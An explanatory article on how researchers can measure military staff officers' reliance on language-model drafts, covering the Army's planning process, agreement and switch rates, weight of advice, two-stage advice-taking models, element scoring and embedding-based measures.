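# Measuring reliance on language-model drafts in military staff work

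## Why staff products have no accept-or-reject decision

A military staff is the group of officers and soldiers who gather information, plan and write on behalf of a commander. A staff product is anything the staff writes for its commander or for subordinate units, from a one-page assessment of fuel stocks to an order with dozens of annexes. Since December 2025, members of US staffs have been able to use an official platform to ask a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for a first draft.

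Pentagon personnel have wide access to language models. On 31 August 2026 the department's internal AI portal, GenAI.mil, added Grok and a military version of ChatGPT, which is cleared for sensitive but unclassified material, alongside Google's Gemini (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). Three weeks later James Mazol, a senior research official, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million were using generative AI almost daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure, presumably because officials count users differently. All these figures count people, including clerks and accountants as well as planners. Combat orders are mostly classified, which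 keeps much operational planning off the unclassified portal, but Mazol said the models would go onto the secret and top-secret networks too.

Measuring reliance on these drafts means finding out how much the model's output determined what the staff decided and wrote. Researchers have studied reliance on advice for decades, mostly in experiments where a person either accepts or rejects a recommendation. Staff officers seldom accept or reject a whole draft. Several of them cut it up, combine it with other people's work and reword what is left before a commander signs anything. The steps a staff takes from mission to order show where the usual counts of accepted and rejected advice fail.

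### From mission to order

A US Army division has well over 10,000 soldiers, and its headquarters divides planning among cells by time horizon. Harrell (2026), an Army major writing for the Center for Army Lessons Learned in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (LSCO is large-scale combat operations), explains that the current operations cell controls the present fight, the future operations cell prepares the next one, and the plans cell works on what follows. The plans cell has nine authorised posts and the future operations cell has five, so both borrow specialists from the rest of the staff.

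Their method is the military decision-making process. Its seven steps appear on the cover of an older Army manual, the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, and current doctrine keeps the same sequence:

1. Receipt of mission. An order arrives from the headquarters above, and the staff works out how much time it has.
2. Mission analysis. The staff establishes what the order requires, what it knows about the enemy, the terrain and its own forces, and what it has to assume.
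3. Course of action development. Planners sketch candidate plans.
4. Course of action analysis. The staff wargames each candidate, playing it out against the enemy's likely reactions.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff judges the candidates against a common set of criteria.
6. Course of action approval. The commander picks one, alters one or sends the staff back to work.
7. Orders production. The staff writes up the chosen plan and issues it.

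Along the way the headquarters sends out warning orders, short notices that let subordinate units start planning in parallel.

Planning continues after step seven and through the execution of the operation, according to *The Operations Process* (2022), a chapter of the Army's manual on operations. Staffs revise the plan through fragmentary orders, which change parts of an earlier order. Harrell quotes the Army's planning manual, which defines a plan or order as "an interim product". In combat, a division carries out the steps in its daily meetings. A battle update brief serves as a short mission analysis, a plans working group develops courses of action, and the commanding general approves one at a plans update brief.

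### Three products and the people who change them

Most staff sections spend their days on the running estimate. Army doctrine defines it as "the continuous assessment of the current situation", used to judge whether the operation is going as the commander intended and whether the staff can support what comes next. One standard template covers, in order, the situation, the mission, the courses of action, their analysis, their comparison, and recommendations and conclusions. Each section updates its own estimate around the clock and briefs the commander from it, so there is no final version.

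*Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2* (Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, 2024) criticizes staffs for too often briefing raw data, such as vehicle counts, without saying what the data mean. In its example, 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, and the commander needs the nine. The same example can describe what a language model contributes. A model that collects the two, the four and the three saves a logistics officer some work. If it also supplies the nine and the officer passes that on, the commander hears the model's conclusion.

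A course of action is a candidate plan for carrying out the mission, which the staff compares with others. In a division, the plans cell writes it, other sections contribute and criticise, and the commanding general approves. Much of the interest in automation has focused on developing courses of action. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action, and warns against overreliance on the output of such systems.

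Commanders often have less of a choice between courses of action than the seven steps call for. Brender (2025), a retired major who taught the process, writes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* that staffs have got used to producing one directed course of action "with two throwaways". If a model drafts all three, the commander's rejection of the two throwaways doesn't measure anyone's reliance on the model.

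The operation order is the product that subordinate units act on. It has five paragraphs in a fixed sequence: situation, mission, execution, sustainment (supply, maintenance, medical care), and command and signal (who is in charge, where, and how they communicate). The plans cell drafts it with a day-by-day schedule. The future operations cell then refines the schedule, ideally into blocks of two or four hours, and replaces assumptions with facts as reports come in. Harrell wants a fresh team to do this because it will spot changes that the original planners miss "after days of admiring the same problem", but he reports that in practice the handover is often just files dropped into a folder. The commander approves the resulting order.

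Fewer people handle the text at lower levels of command. Planners in a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, are often young and inexperienced, and Scott (2024) observes in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* that one primary planner typically ends up planning the operation.

Deadlines affect all of this work. Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, a headquarters spends at most a third of the available time on its own planning and leaves the rest to the units below it. With 72 hours until the operation, the division staff gets 24. Harrell estimates that a properly manned plans cell needs about two days for the full process, which under the same rule requires six days' notice. According to the Army handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process*, units short of time often omit steps. Even the work they finish can arrive late. In an Army training observation quoted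 in Small Wars Journal, division working groups' outputs were out of date because of when the groups met.

A tool that drafts a course of action in a minute is attractive under these conditions. But a staff with 24 hours and a usable draft has little reason to write its own version first, and probably won't. Without that version, researchers can't tell what the staff would have decided unaided.

### Reliance, trust and convenience

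Reliance is the behaviour of letting the model's output determine what one decides or writes. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects the other party to act well. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) distinguishes the two because people also rely on systems for other reasons, such as saving time or reducing workload. An officer who doesn't trust the model may still send out its paragraph at two in the morning because the order is due at four, and a questionnaire about trust would miss that reliance.

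Convenience is narrower. It means keeping the model's wording because that saves labour, while the judgements in the text are one's own. Suppose an officer has already decided which brigade should lead the attack, asks the model to write that up and keeps the paragraph. The officer has saved some typing. A second officer with no view on the question asks the model which brigade should lead and keeps an identical paragraph. The second officer has relied on the model's judgement, and nothing in the two texts distinguishes the cases. (Haste can cause either one. What matters is who made the choice.)

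Neither word implies a mistake. Reliance is appropriate when people rely on the model where that improves the result and don't where it worsens it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two ways to fail: overreliance, such as adopting a wrong output, and underreliance, such as ignoring an output that would have helped.

### How studies usually count reliance

Most experiments on AI advice use classification tasks. The participant sees a case, picks a label from a short list, and sees the label that the AI system picked. Even the few studies of language models that Ibrahim and colleagues found had mostly kept to this format, with people judging whether factual statements were true or false. Two counts dominate:

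$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the final answer matches the advice}}{\text{all cases}}$$

$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switches to the advice}}{\text{cases where the first answer differed from the advice}}$$

Two imaginary intelligence officers each label 20 images as "tank" or "truck", see the model's label, and then give a final answer. Neither changes an answer that already matched the model's.

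| | Officer A | Officer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer matches the model's | 12 | 6 |
| First answer differs | 8 | 14 |
| Switches to the model's answer | 2 | 8 |
| Final answer matches the model's | 14 | 14 |
| Agreement rate | 14/20 = 70% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Switch fraction | 2/8 = 25% | 8/14 = 57% |

The agreement rate is the same for both, although officer B gave way far more often. Agreement lumps together people who followed the advice and people who thought the same anyway, which is the objection that Ibrahim and colleagues raise against it. The switch fraction avoids the problem, at the price of requiring a first answer from before the advice appeared. Both counts also require an answer that either matches the advice or doesn't. (A third measure, weight of advice, relaxes this last requirement for numerical estimates by recording how far a person moved.)

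### One draft on its way to a signature

Now consider an invented but ordinary case. A division has to cross a river. A planner in the plans cell gives a language model the mission analysis and asks for a course of action. The draft contains six decision elements, meaning separable choices or estimates:

- 2nd Brigade is the main effort, the unit with first call on support.
- The crossing site is north of the town.
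- The crossing starts at 0400.
- A road forms the boundary between the two leading brigades.
- One battalion stays in reserve.
- A feint to the south draws the enemy away.

In the first step, extraction, the planner copies the site, the start time, the boundary and the feint from the draft onto a slide. The planner leaves out the line on the main effort, having picked 2nd Brigade before opening the chat window, and also leaves out the reserve.

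Next the planner merges the slide with a plan colleagues sketched on a whiteboard. An engineer points out that the bridging equipment can't be in place by 0400, so the start moves to 0500. The future operations cell then rewrites everything into two-hour blocks, shifts the boundary from the road to a nearby stream, and holds back two battalions instead of one. By now almost none of the model's sentences remain. At the approval briefing, the commanding general likes the plan but wants the feint to become a real second crossing if the northern one fails. The staff makes the change, and the general signs an order with, say, 30 decision elements.

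The agreement rate depends on how the analyst counts. If the whole document counts as one case, the rate is 0%, because the order doesn't match the draft. If each element counts separately, the crossing site and the main effort match exactly, which gives 2 out of 6, or 33%. An analyst who accepts near matches would add the start time, the boundary and the feint and report 5 out of 6, or 83%. An analyst who wants to measure how much of the order came from the draft would divide the two exact matches by 30 and get 7%. The definition of agreement rate gives no basis for choosing among these figures. One of the two exact matches, the main effort, also involved no reliance on the draft.

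The switch fraction is even less suitable. Its denominator is the number of first answers that differ from the draft, which is zero here because the planner's only first answer, the main effort, agreed with the draft. It is also unclear whose answers should count, since the planner took the 0400 start from the model, the engineer overruled it, and the general approved 0500 without having seen 0400.

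The planner in the example prompted the model only once, but there are usually several rounds. If the planner had written "look north of the town" in a second prompt, the crossing site would have been partly the planner's idea before it appeared in a draft. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that, for language models in general, back-and-forth use removes the clean separation between the person's contribution and the system's that researchers assume when they run experiments with advice. They add that people can rely on an output at the level of a word, a sentence or a whole topic, and can accept its general direction while doubting particular facts.

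Step six of the process is an accept-or-reject decision, but the decision is about the staff's plan, not the model's draft. The general in the example accepted the plan and may not have known that there was a draft.

The general is still responsible for the order, which is the practical reason to measure reliance. The general can ask the engineer about the riverbanks if the northern site came from an engineer's reconnaissance. But if it came from the model and four officers passed it along because it looked reasonable, there may be nobody in the room who can explain it. Canter (2026), an Army officer who argues for automating much staff work, warns in *Automating the Action Officer* that automating too much would lose "the chain of human accountability".

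A human signature isn't proof of human oversight either. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out that an operator's presence doesn't establish oversight, and they treat operators' reliance on a system as a variable that affects how well command and control performs. As an example of what is coming, they cite Agent Network, a Pentagon programme from June 2026 in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. For the river crossing, a usable measure of reliance would at least let the general know which of the 30 choices to ask about before signing.

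## Weight of advice in judge-advisor experiments

Weight of advice measures how far a planner's estimate moves toward the advice. For example, a planner estimates that a brigade will need 6 hours to cross a river, a language model estimates 10, and the planner writes 7 into the plan. The agreement rate counts this as a miss, although the model's estimate evidently moved the planner's by an hour.

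### The procedure and the formula

The measure comes from the judge-advisor system, an experimental set-up that psychologists trace to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). It is now the most common way of measuring advice-taking, according to Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. An experiment has three steps:

1. The judge, meaning the person who has to answer, estimates some quantity alone.
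2. The judge sees the advisor's estimate. The advisor can be one person, several people or an algorithm, and doesn't have to argue for the number.
3. The judge gives a final estimate, which can be the same as the first. Some experimenters pay for accuracy.

The quantities are usually things like the distance between two cities or the weight of a stranger in a photograph. The formula compares the distance the judge moved with the distance the judge could have moved:

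$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

For the river crossing this is (7 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0.25, so the planner moved a quarter of the way to the model's figure. A planner who stays at 6 has a weight of 0, one who adopts the model's 10 has a weight of 1, and one who moves to 8, the midpoint, has a weight of 0.5. The final estimate is also a weighted average of the two figures, with 0.25 on the model's and 0.75 on the planner's first estimate, since 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7.

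Weight of advice can't be calculated without the person's first estimate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) makes this point about final answers that are close to a model's prediction. Suppose the advice is 10 hours and two planners both finish at 9.5, so the finished plans show the same number. If one planner started at 5, the weight is 4.5/5 = 0.9. If the other started at 9.4, it is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

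Some studies, including *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, treat the size of the shift as a behavioural measure of trust, although it measures reliance.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula divides by the gap between the advice and the first estimate. If the two are equal, the weight is undefined, and if they are close, a modest change produces an enormous weight. A judge can also overshoot the advice, which gives a value above 1, or move away from it, which gives a value below 0. Here are five invented planners who all see the model's 10 hours:

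| Planner | First estimate | Final estimate | Weight of advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 7 | 0.25 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 9.5 | 11 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 7 | −0.5 |
| E | 10 | 10 | undefined |

Planner E has to be left out of any average. The mean of the other four is 0.69, and nearly all of that comes from planner C, who changed the estimate by an hour and a half. The usual remedy is truncation, which turns every value above 1 into 1 and every value below 0 into 0. Truncation lowers the mean to 0.31. Excluding C and D instead gives a mean of 0.13.

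*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, cuts weight-of-advice values off at −1 and 1, which preserves movement away from the advice and would give a mean of 0.19 here. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) allows magnitudes up to 5, because people who combine advice with their own knowledge may end up more confident than the advice was. Under that rule the mean is 0.69 again.

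In large experiments these choices matter less than the table suggests. When 299 students made fifteen estimates each, alone or in pairs, the advice equalled the first estimate in 5.6% of trials, 2% of the weights were above 1, and 3.2% were below 0. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) likewise puts out-of-range values at perhaps under 5% of cases. But a staff exercise might yield only a few dozen estimates, so a single planner like C can determine the result.

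Rounding causes a related problem. If planners work in whole hours and the model's figure is one hour away from a planner's first estimate, a planner who stays within that range can only keep the first estimate, for a weight of 0, or adopt the model's figure, for a weight of 1. The weight is most informative when the judge's first estimate is far from the advisor's.

Excluding trials where the advice matches the judge's initial estimate can also hide an effect of the advice, because confirmation can make the judge more confident. A planner who is only half-convinced of a 10-hour estimate and then sees the model give 10 may stop looking for a second opinion. Weight of advice doesn't capture this effect because it measures only changes in the estimate.

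### How much weight people give

Judges usually underweight advice, meaning they move less than halfway towards it. An often-cited 2006 review put the typical mean weight at 0.2 to 0.3. Bailey and colleagues later pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a mean weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). They also found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the published literature, so the true average may be lower.

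One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not the advisor's. If so, a language model that supports its estimate of 10 hours with three plausible paragraphs might get more weight than it would by giving only the number. Most experiments in this literature used advice that was only a number.

The description of the advisor made the clearest difference in the pooled data. Judges moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards those with a neutral description and 48% towards those whose description suggested high quality. Bailey and colleagues left the actual accuracy of the advice out of the combined analysis because they could code it for only 35% of their results. When the description was neutral, judges moved 35% of the way on questions with one objectively correct answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones,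 such as forecasts of stock prices. A staff's guess about what the enemy will do next is closer to the second kind. If the result carries over, planners would rely on a model most when its answer is hardest to check.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested whether people weigh advice differently when they believe it comes from an algorithm, changing only the label on the advice. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then all saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. The mean weight of advice was 0.45 among those who believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who believed it came from other people. The pattern held for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). When 119 academic researchers tried to predict the attraction result, they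 expected, on average, that people would give more weight to advice from other people.

Even the higher weights were lower than the algorithm warranted. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advisor was one person chosen at random from the same pool. Participants should have moved nearly all the way to the algorithm's estimate, but they moved only about a third of the way.

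The participants most like military staff were 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. They made one weight estimate and three forecasts, including whether Britain would trigger its exit from the European Union by a given date. They gave little weight to any advice, whatever its label, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who saw advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. But they were answering a voluntary survey, with an iPad raffle as the incentive. They weren't tired, nobody was waiting for an order from them, and the advice saved them no work, so the result doesn't show that military staffs will ignore language models.

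### What an average hides

Suppose ten planners on one staff all give the model's estimates a weight of 0.3. On a second staff, seven planners ignore the model and three copy its figure. The mean weight is 0.3 on both staffs, but three of the estimates in the second staff's plan come entirely from the model.

Real data look more like the second staff's. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) point out in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* that the distribution of weights typically has peaks at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. People who don't move at all lower the mean a lot, so "people move 30% towards advice" can be a poor description of what most of them do.

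Their model splits the process into two stages. In the first, the judge declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. In the second, which only compromisers reach, the judge settles on how far to move:

$$\text{weight} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p_{\text{decline}} \\ 1 & \text{with probability } p_{\text{adopt}} \\ \text{between 0 and 1, with mean } \mu & \text{with probability } p_{\text{compromise}} \end{cases}$$

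The three probabilities add up to 1, and the expected weight is therefore

$$p_{\text{adopt}} + p_{\text{compromise}} \times \mu$$

Researchers fit both stages at once, using one regression for the choice and another for the size of the compromise. They can then check whether a factor such as the distance between the advice and the first estimate affects the choice, the size, or both.

The split is useful because the mean weight can rise even when the judges who compromise move no further toward the advice. Suppose 40% of judges decline the advice, 10% adopt it, and the 50% who compromise move 0.4 of the way on average. The expected weight is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.30. If 15% of all judges then switch from declining to adopting and the compromisers don't change, the expected weight rises to 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.45. These probabilities are invented, but the two means match the ones in the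 photograph experiment.

Himmelstein and Budescu found much the same thing when they reanalysed the data from Logg and colleagues. The algorithm label affected the first-stage choice but not the averaging that follows it. The expert participants, who were national security professionals, discounted advice heavily overall, but they were also more likely to adopt it outright when it carried the algorithm label. The averages had obscured this effect.

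Another reanalysis, of estimated distances between European capitals, found that judges gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. When the advice was close, this was because judges more often declined to change their estimate at all. That makes sense, since a planner who has estimated 6 hours has little reason to change it to 6.25.

The largest count so far of how often judges decline advice, compromise or adopt it fully is in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues that applies the two-stage model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise is the most frequent response, and full adoption is fairly rare. But the rates vary widely between studies and between people, and in some studies judges declined more often than they compromised. A rate from one setting is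 therefore weak evidence about another, and for military staffs it would be better to report the three rates separately than to borrow a typical mean.

The rate of full adoption in these experiments is a poor forecast for drafts, because typing a new number costs a judge nothing.

### The best possible weight

Calling 0.3 "too low" assumes that some other weight is right. The usual benchmark is 0.5, and it holds when the judge and the advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The general case takes a little algebra. Let $\sigma_J^2$ be the variance of the judge's errors and $\sigma_A^2$ the variance of the advisor's, and assume that neither is systematically too high or too low. If the judge gives the advice a weight $w$, the error variance of the final estimate is

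$$(1-w)^2\sigma_J^2 + w^2\sigma_A^2$$

which is smallest when

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_J^2}{\sigma_J^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

The best weight on the model's advice is 0.75 if the planner's error variance is three times the model's, and 0.5 if the variances are equal. It is never 0 or 1 as long as both make errors, so a judge who knows the two variances should always give some weight to both estimates.

Judges don't know the variances and have to guess. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows how to infer this guess from the weight $w$ a judge gives the advice. The perceived precision of the advice, relative to the judge's own estimate, is $w/(1-w)$. The planner with a weight of 0.25 behaved as though the model's estimate were one third as precise as their own.

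If the model is in fact as precise as the planner, a planner who gives its advice a weight of only 0.25 still gets three quarters of the possible reduction in error variance. The variance falls to 62.5% of its original value, compared with 50% at the ideal weight of 0.5. Choosing one figure outright is riskier, because it beats a plain average only if one side's error variance is more than three times the other's and the planner knows which side is more precise.

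All of this depends on the planner and the model making independent errors. If both work from a reconnaissance report that gives the wrong width for a river, no weighting of their estimates will remove the shared error.

The algebra also leaves out a reason for caution. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people bring habits into the laboratory from a world where too much trust can do serious harm and where discounting advice may be sensible. This argument is fairly strong for military staffs, because they have an adversary who wants to mislead them.

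The benchmark also depends on the size of the group receiving advice. If every person's opinion counts equally, an individual should give one advisor a weight of 1/2, and a pair should give the advisor 1/3. Among the 299 students, individuals gave advice a mean weight of 0.36 and pairs gave it 0.23. Both weights were below the benchmark, but their ratio was close to the expected two thirds. By the same rule, a plans cell with nine planners would give the model's estimate a weight of 1/10.

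The rule assumes that the group's members have independent information, but often they don't. On some of the students' tasks, nearly everyone errs in the same direction, so a second person corrects very little. Pairs still gave advice less weight than individuals did on those tasks (0.27 against 0.39). Nine planners who trained at the same school and read the same reports may contribute far less information than nine independent planners would, and a low weight from such a group could reflect either good judgement or misplaced confidence.

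### Influence on the first estimate

The formula treats the first estimate as the judge's own, which is more reasonable for the first question in an experiment than for the twentieth. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, had students estimate distances between European capitals, some with advice and some without. After a practice phase, the first estimates of students without advice were off by 70% of the true distance on average. Students who had been receiving advice had picked up a sense of scale from it, and their first estimates were off by 47% even before they saw advice on the distance in question.

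Students who received advice made final estimates that were 28 percentage points more accurate than those of students who did not. Only 5 of those points came from moving towards the advice at hand, and the rest, about 83% of the improvement, came from learning. In two further experiments, learning accounted for 76% to 94% of the improvement when the advice was of at least moderate quality. Very poor advice produced no such improvement, but it didn't significantly worsen later first estimates either.

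Now return to the planner, who has used the model for several months. It tends to give longer crossing times than the planner used to, and the planner has adjusted. For the next river the planner's first estimate is 9 hours, the model gives 10, and the planner stays at 9. The weight of advice is 0, even though the planner would have said 6 before ever using the model. On a staff that works with a model every day, measured weights could fall while the model's influence grows. (Whether that influence is welcome depends on whether 9 is closer to the truth than 6.)

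### Sonar analysts and mines

Many military judgements aren't made on a scale. A sonar analyst deciding whether an object on the seabed is a mine, for example, can't move a quarter of the way towards "mine". Researchers can still use the three steps of the judge-advisor system in such cases, but they need another way to express the result.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses this kind of design to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants classify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by wing and tail shape, before and after receiving a recommendation. The recommendation comes from either an AI or a human analyst, with high or low confidence, and is sometimes wrong.

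In *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior*, Marques Mourato and Boidot (2026) study sonar analysts of varying experience at the French naval academy. The analysts sort sonar images into mines and non-mines with advice from two humans and an AI. The paper extends an earlier probabilistic model by Tejeda and colleagues and quantifies how advice influences each decision. It reports that models with few parameters can predict the analysts' behaviour. The models also help establish whether differences between analysts or between images matter more, which a single average weight can't do.

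The model is meant to let the navy estimate the effect of an organisational change before making it. In July 2026 the experiment behind the model was still awaiting publication. Its subjects are specialists doing a version of their own job, which makes it more relevant to staff work than experiments in which students guess distances. But unlike a choice of main effort, each image has one true answer, mine or no mine.

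## Applying weight of advice to estimates and courses of action

According to Ibrahim and colleagues, weight of advice is the only common measure of reliance that extends beyond discrete answers. In their example, a person moves a score closer to the AI system's score, but a score is still a single number. A course of action contains some numbers, but it also contains choices between brigades and places, and sentences explaining how the parts fit together. The formula subtracts one answer from another, so it can't be applied to a choice such as which brigade to use.

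Researchers can score each part of the plan separately, or use software to turn the whole text into numbers and measure how much those numbers changed. Both methods need what the planner wrote before seeing the draft, the draft itself, and the final product.

### Scoring the decision elements

The ordinary formula works unchanged for numerical elements, such as travel times, force ratios and probabilities of enemy action. The analyst uses the switch fraction for choices, such as the main effort or the location of the reserve.

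In this invented case a planner spends half an hour outlining a river crossing, reads a model's draft, and then finishes the plan.

| Decision element | First product | Draft | Final product | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main effort | 1st Brigade | 2nd Brigade | 2nd Brigade | switched |
| Location of the reserve | woods | town | woods | not switched |
| Hours for the main effort to reach the river | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.50 |
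| Attackers per defender at the crossing site | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a counterattack within a day | 30% | 70% | 40% | 0.25 |

The planner switched on one of the two choices and moved an average of a third of the way toward the draft on the three numbers. An analyst who wants a single figure can count a switch as 1 and a refusal as 0, which gives a mean of 0.40 across all five items. Reporting the two results separately is safer, because a switch is all or nothing.

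Even for numerical estimates, the weight of advice depends on the scale. The force ratio in the table has a weight of 0.25. If the ratio is expressed as defenders per attacker, the same three judgements become 0.33, 0.20 and 0.29, and the weight is 0.36. Taking logarithms first gives 0.30 for either form of the ratio. The choice of scale matters just as much for small probabilities. A planner who moves from 2% to 10% after seeing 20% has a weight of 0.44 on the percentage scale and 0.68 on the log-odds scale, which treats a change from 2% to 4% as roughly doubling the risk. Either scale is valid, but the analyst should choose one before looking at the data.

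Some elements have no first answer. If the draft includes a feint that the outline didn't mention, the planner may have rejected the idea or may not have reached it in half an hour. Adopting the feint is a switch only if the planner had rejected it. A short outline leaves out most of what a finished order contains, so there will be many such additions, and they should be measured separately as the number adopted divided by the number offered. A planner may also choose an option that was in neither the outline nor the draft. Dropping 1st Brigade for the 3rd in this way isn't a switch to the draft's answer, although the draft may have prompted the planner to doubt the original choice.

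People can decide on each element separately when asked. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), people writing a proposal accepted or rejected separate AI suggestions about its theory, data source and interpretation of results, and gave reasons. In 22 cases, they rejected a suggested interpretation because of a flaw in its logic. When they accepted one, they most often gave a vague endorsement with no specific reason (15 cases). A switch count gives a vague acceptance the same score as a well-argued one.

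### Weighting, dependence and coding

The mean of 0.40 gives the choice of main effort the same weight as the estimate of travel time, which no commander would accept. If the main effort counts four times as much as each other element, the mean rises to 0.63. If the reserve counts four times as much, the mean falls to 0.25, even though the planner behaved identically in both cases. Commanders who haven't seen any of the texts could rate the elements' importance in advance, or researchers could publish the results element by element and leave the weighting to the reader.

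Dependence between elements is harder to deal with. The planner's first estimate of 4 hours was for 1st Brigade, and the final estimate of 5 hours is for 2nd Brigade, which starts from somewhere else. The planner may have measured the new route on a map and got 5 hours without considering the model's estimate of 6 hours. In that case the weight of 0.50 is an artefact, because the two estimates are for different brigades. Asking for both brigades' travel times at the outset would fix this, but the list of questions grows quickly. The alternative is to score only the choice that the others follow from. Without the travel time, the mean in the example is 0.38.

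Dependence between elements of a plan also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A change of main effort can alter the route, the boundary, the travel time and the supply plan, so an analyst who counts five switches has observed only one decision. Twenty elements from one planner provide less evidence than one element from each of twenty planners, so the statistical analysis has to group elements by plan.

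Somebody also has to read the texts and decide what the elements are. Is a crossing "at the old ferry landing" the same choice as one "north of the town", if the landing is north of the town? Two coders should work independently, ideally without knowing which text came from the model, and then check how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because coders who rarely record a switch will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

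$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two coders each record a switch in 30% of 50 choices and agree on 40 of the 50, $p_o$ is 0.80, $p_e$ is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and kappa is 0.52. That is mediocre for a measure that a general is supposed to use to decide which choices to ask about.

Small studies often don't calculate agreement between coders. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, an exploratory study of AI-assisted writing by Welzel and Vincent (2026), one author coded the participants' reflections and the other reviewed the results, but they didn't calculate agreement.

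### Measuring the movement of a whole text

Embeddings would avoid the coding. An encoder is a program that converts a text into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. Each embedding is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

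The simplest application is to take the cosine similarity between the AI's text and the final text. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) does this for each passage an AI system contributed and gives longer passages more weight. This method doesn't require a first product written before the writer sees the AI's text but, like the agreement rate, it gives a high score to a writer who would have said the same thing without the AI.

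Weight of advice can be carried over by treating the three texts as points. Let $i$ be the embedding of the first product, $a$ that of the draft and $f$ that of the final product. Then

$$w = \frac{(f - i) \cdot (a - i)}{|a - i|^2}$$

The dot in the numerator means the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Geometrically, $w$ is how far the text moved in the direction of the draft, as a fraction of the distance to the draft.

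A map shows how it works in two dimensions. A planner first puts the reserve at some point, the draft puts it 10 km further east, and the final plan has it 4 km east and 3 km north of the original point. So $f - i$ is (4, 3), $a - i$ is (10, 0), and $w$ = (4 × 10 + 3 × 0) / 10² = 0.4. The reserve moved 5 km in all, 4 km of it towards the draft's location and 3 km sideways. With only one dimension, $f - i$ and $a - i$ are ordinary numbers, one factor of $a - i$ cancels, and what remains is the usual formula:

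$$w = \frac{(f - i)(a - i)}{(a - i)^2} = \frac{f - i}{a - i}$$

This version extends weight of advice. No published study appears to have used it, though some of its parts are in use. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) measures the shift between the embeddings of a first and a second draft, which corresponds to $f - i$, and compares revisions by models with a human reference. Grammar edits by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini shifted the text by 0.04 to 0.05, while their "minimal" edits shifted it by 0.24 to 0.35.

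### What the embedding formula misses

Distances between embeddings are less dependable than distances on a map, where 4 km east means the same thing everywhere. The errors are largest for some of the most important parts of an order.

Negation is the clearest case. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and compared it with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. One encoder gave the paraphrase a cosine of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Eight of the nine encoders in the example put the negation closer, and the ninth had a tie. (The example is a bad one for the encoders. Across the sentence pairs that people had rated most alike, the paraphrase was closer in 77% of cases.)

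These figures show that $w$ could be higher for a planner who overrules the model than for one who accepts its decision. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two texts is 2(1 − cosine), so rewording the sentence moves it by a squared distance of 0.36 and reversing it by 0.12. Suppose a draft both reverses a planner's decision and words everything differently, and assume for simplicity that the two changes are at right angles. The squared distance to the draft is then 0.48. A planner who accepts the reversal but keeps their own wording has a $w$ of 0.12/0.48 = 0.25, while one who rejects the reversal but borrows the model's wording has a $w$ of 0.36/0.48 = 0.75.

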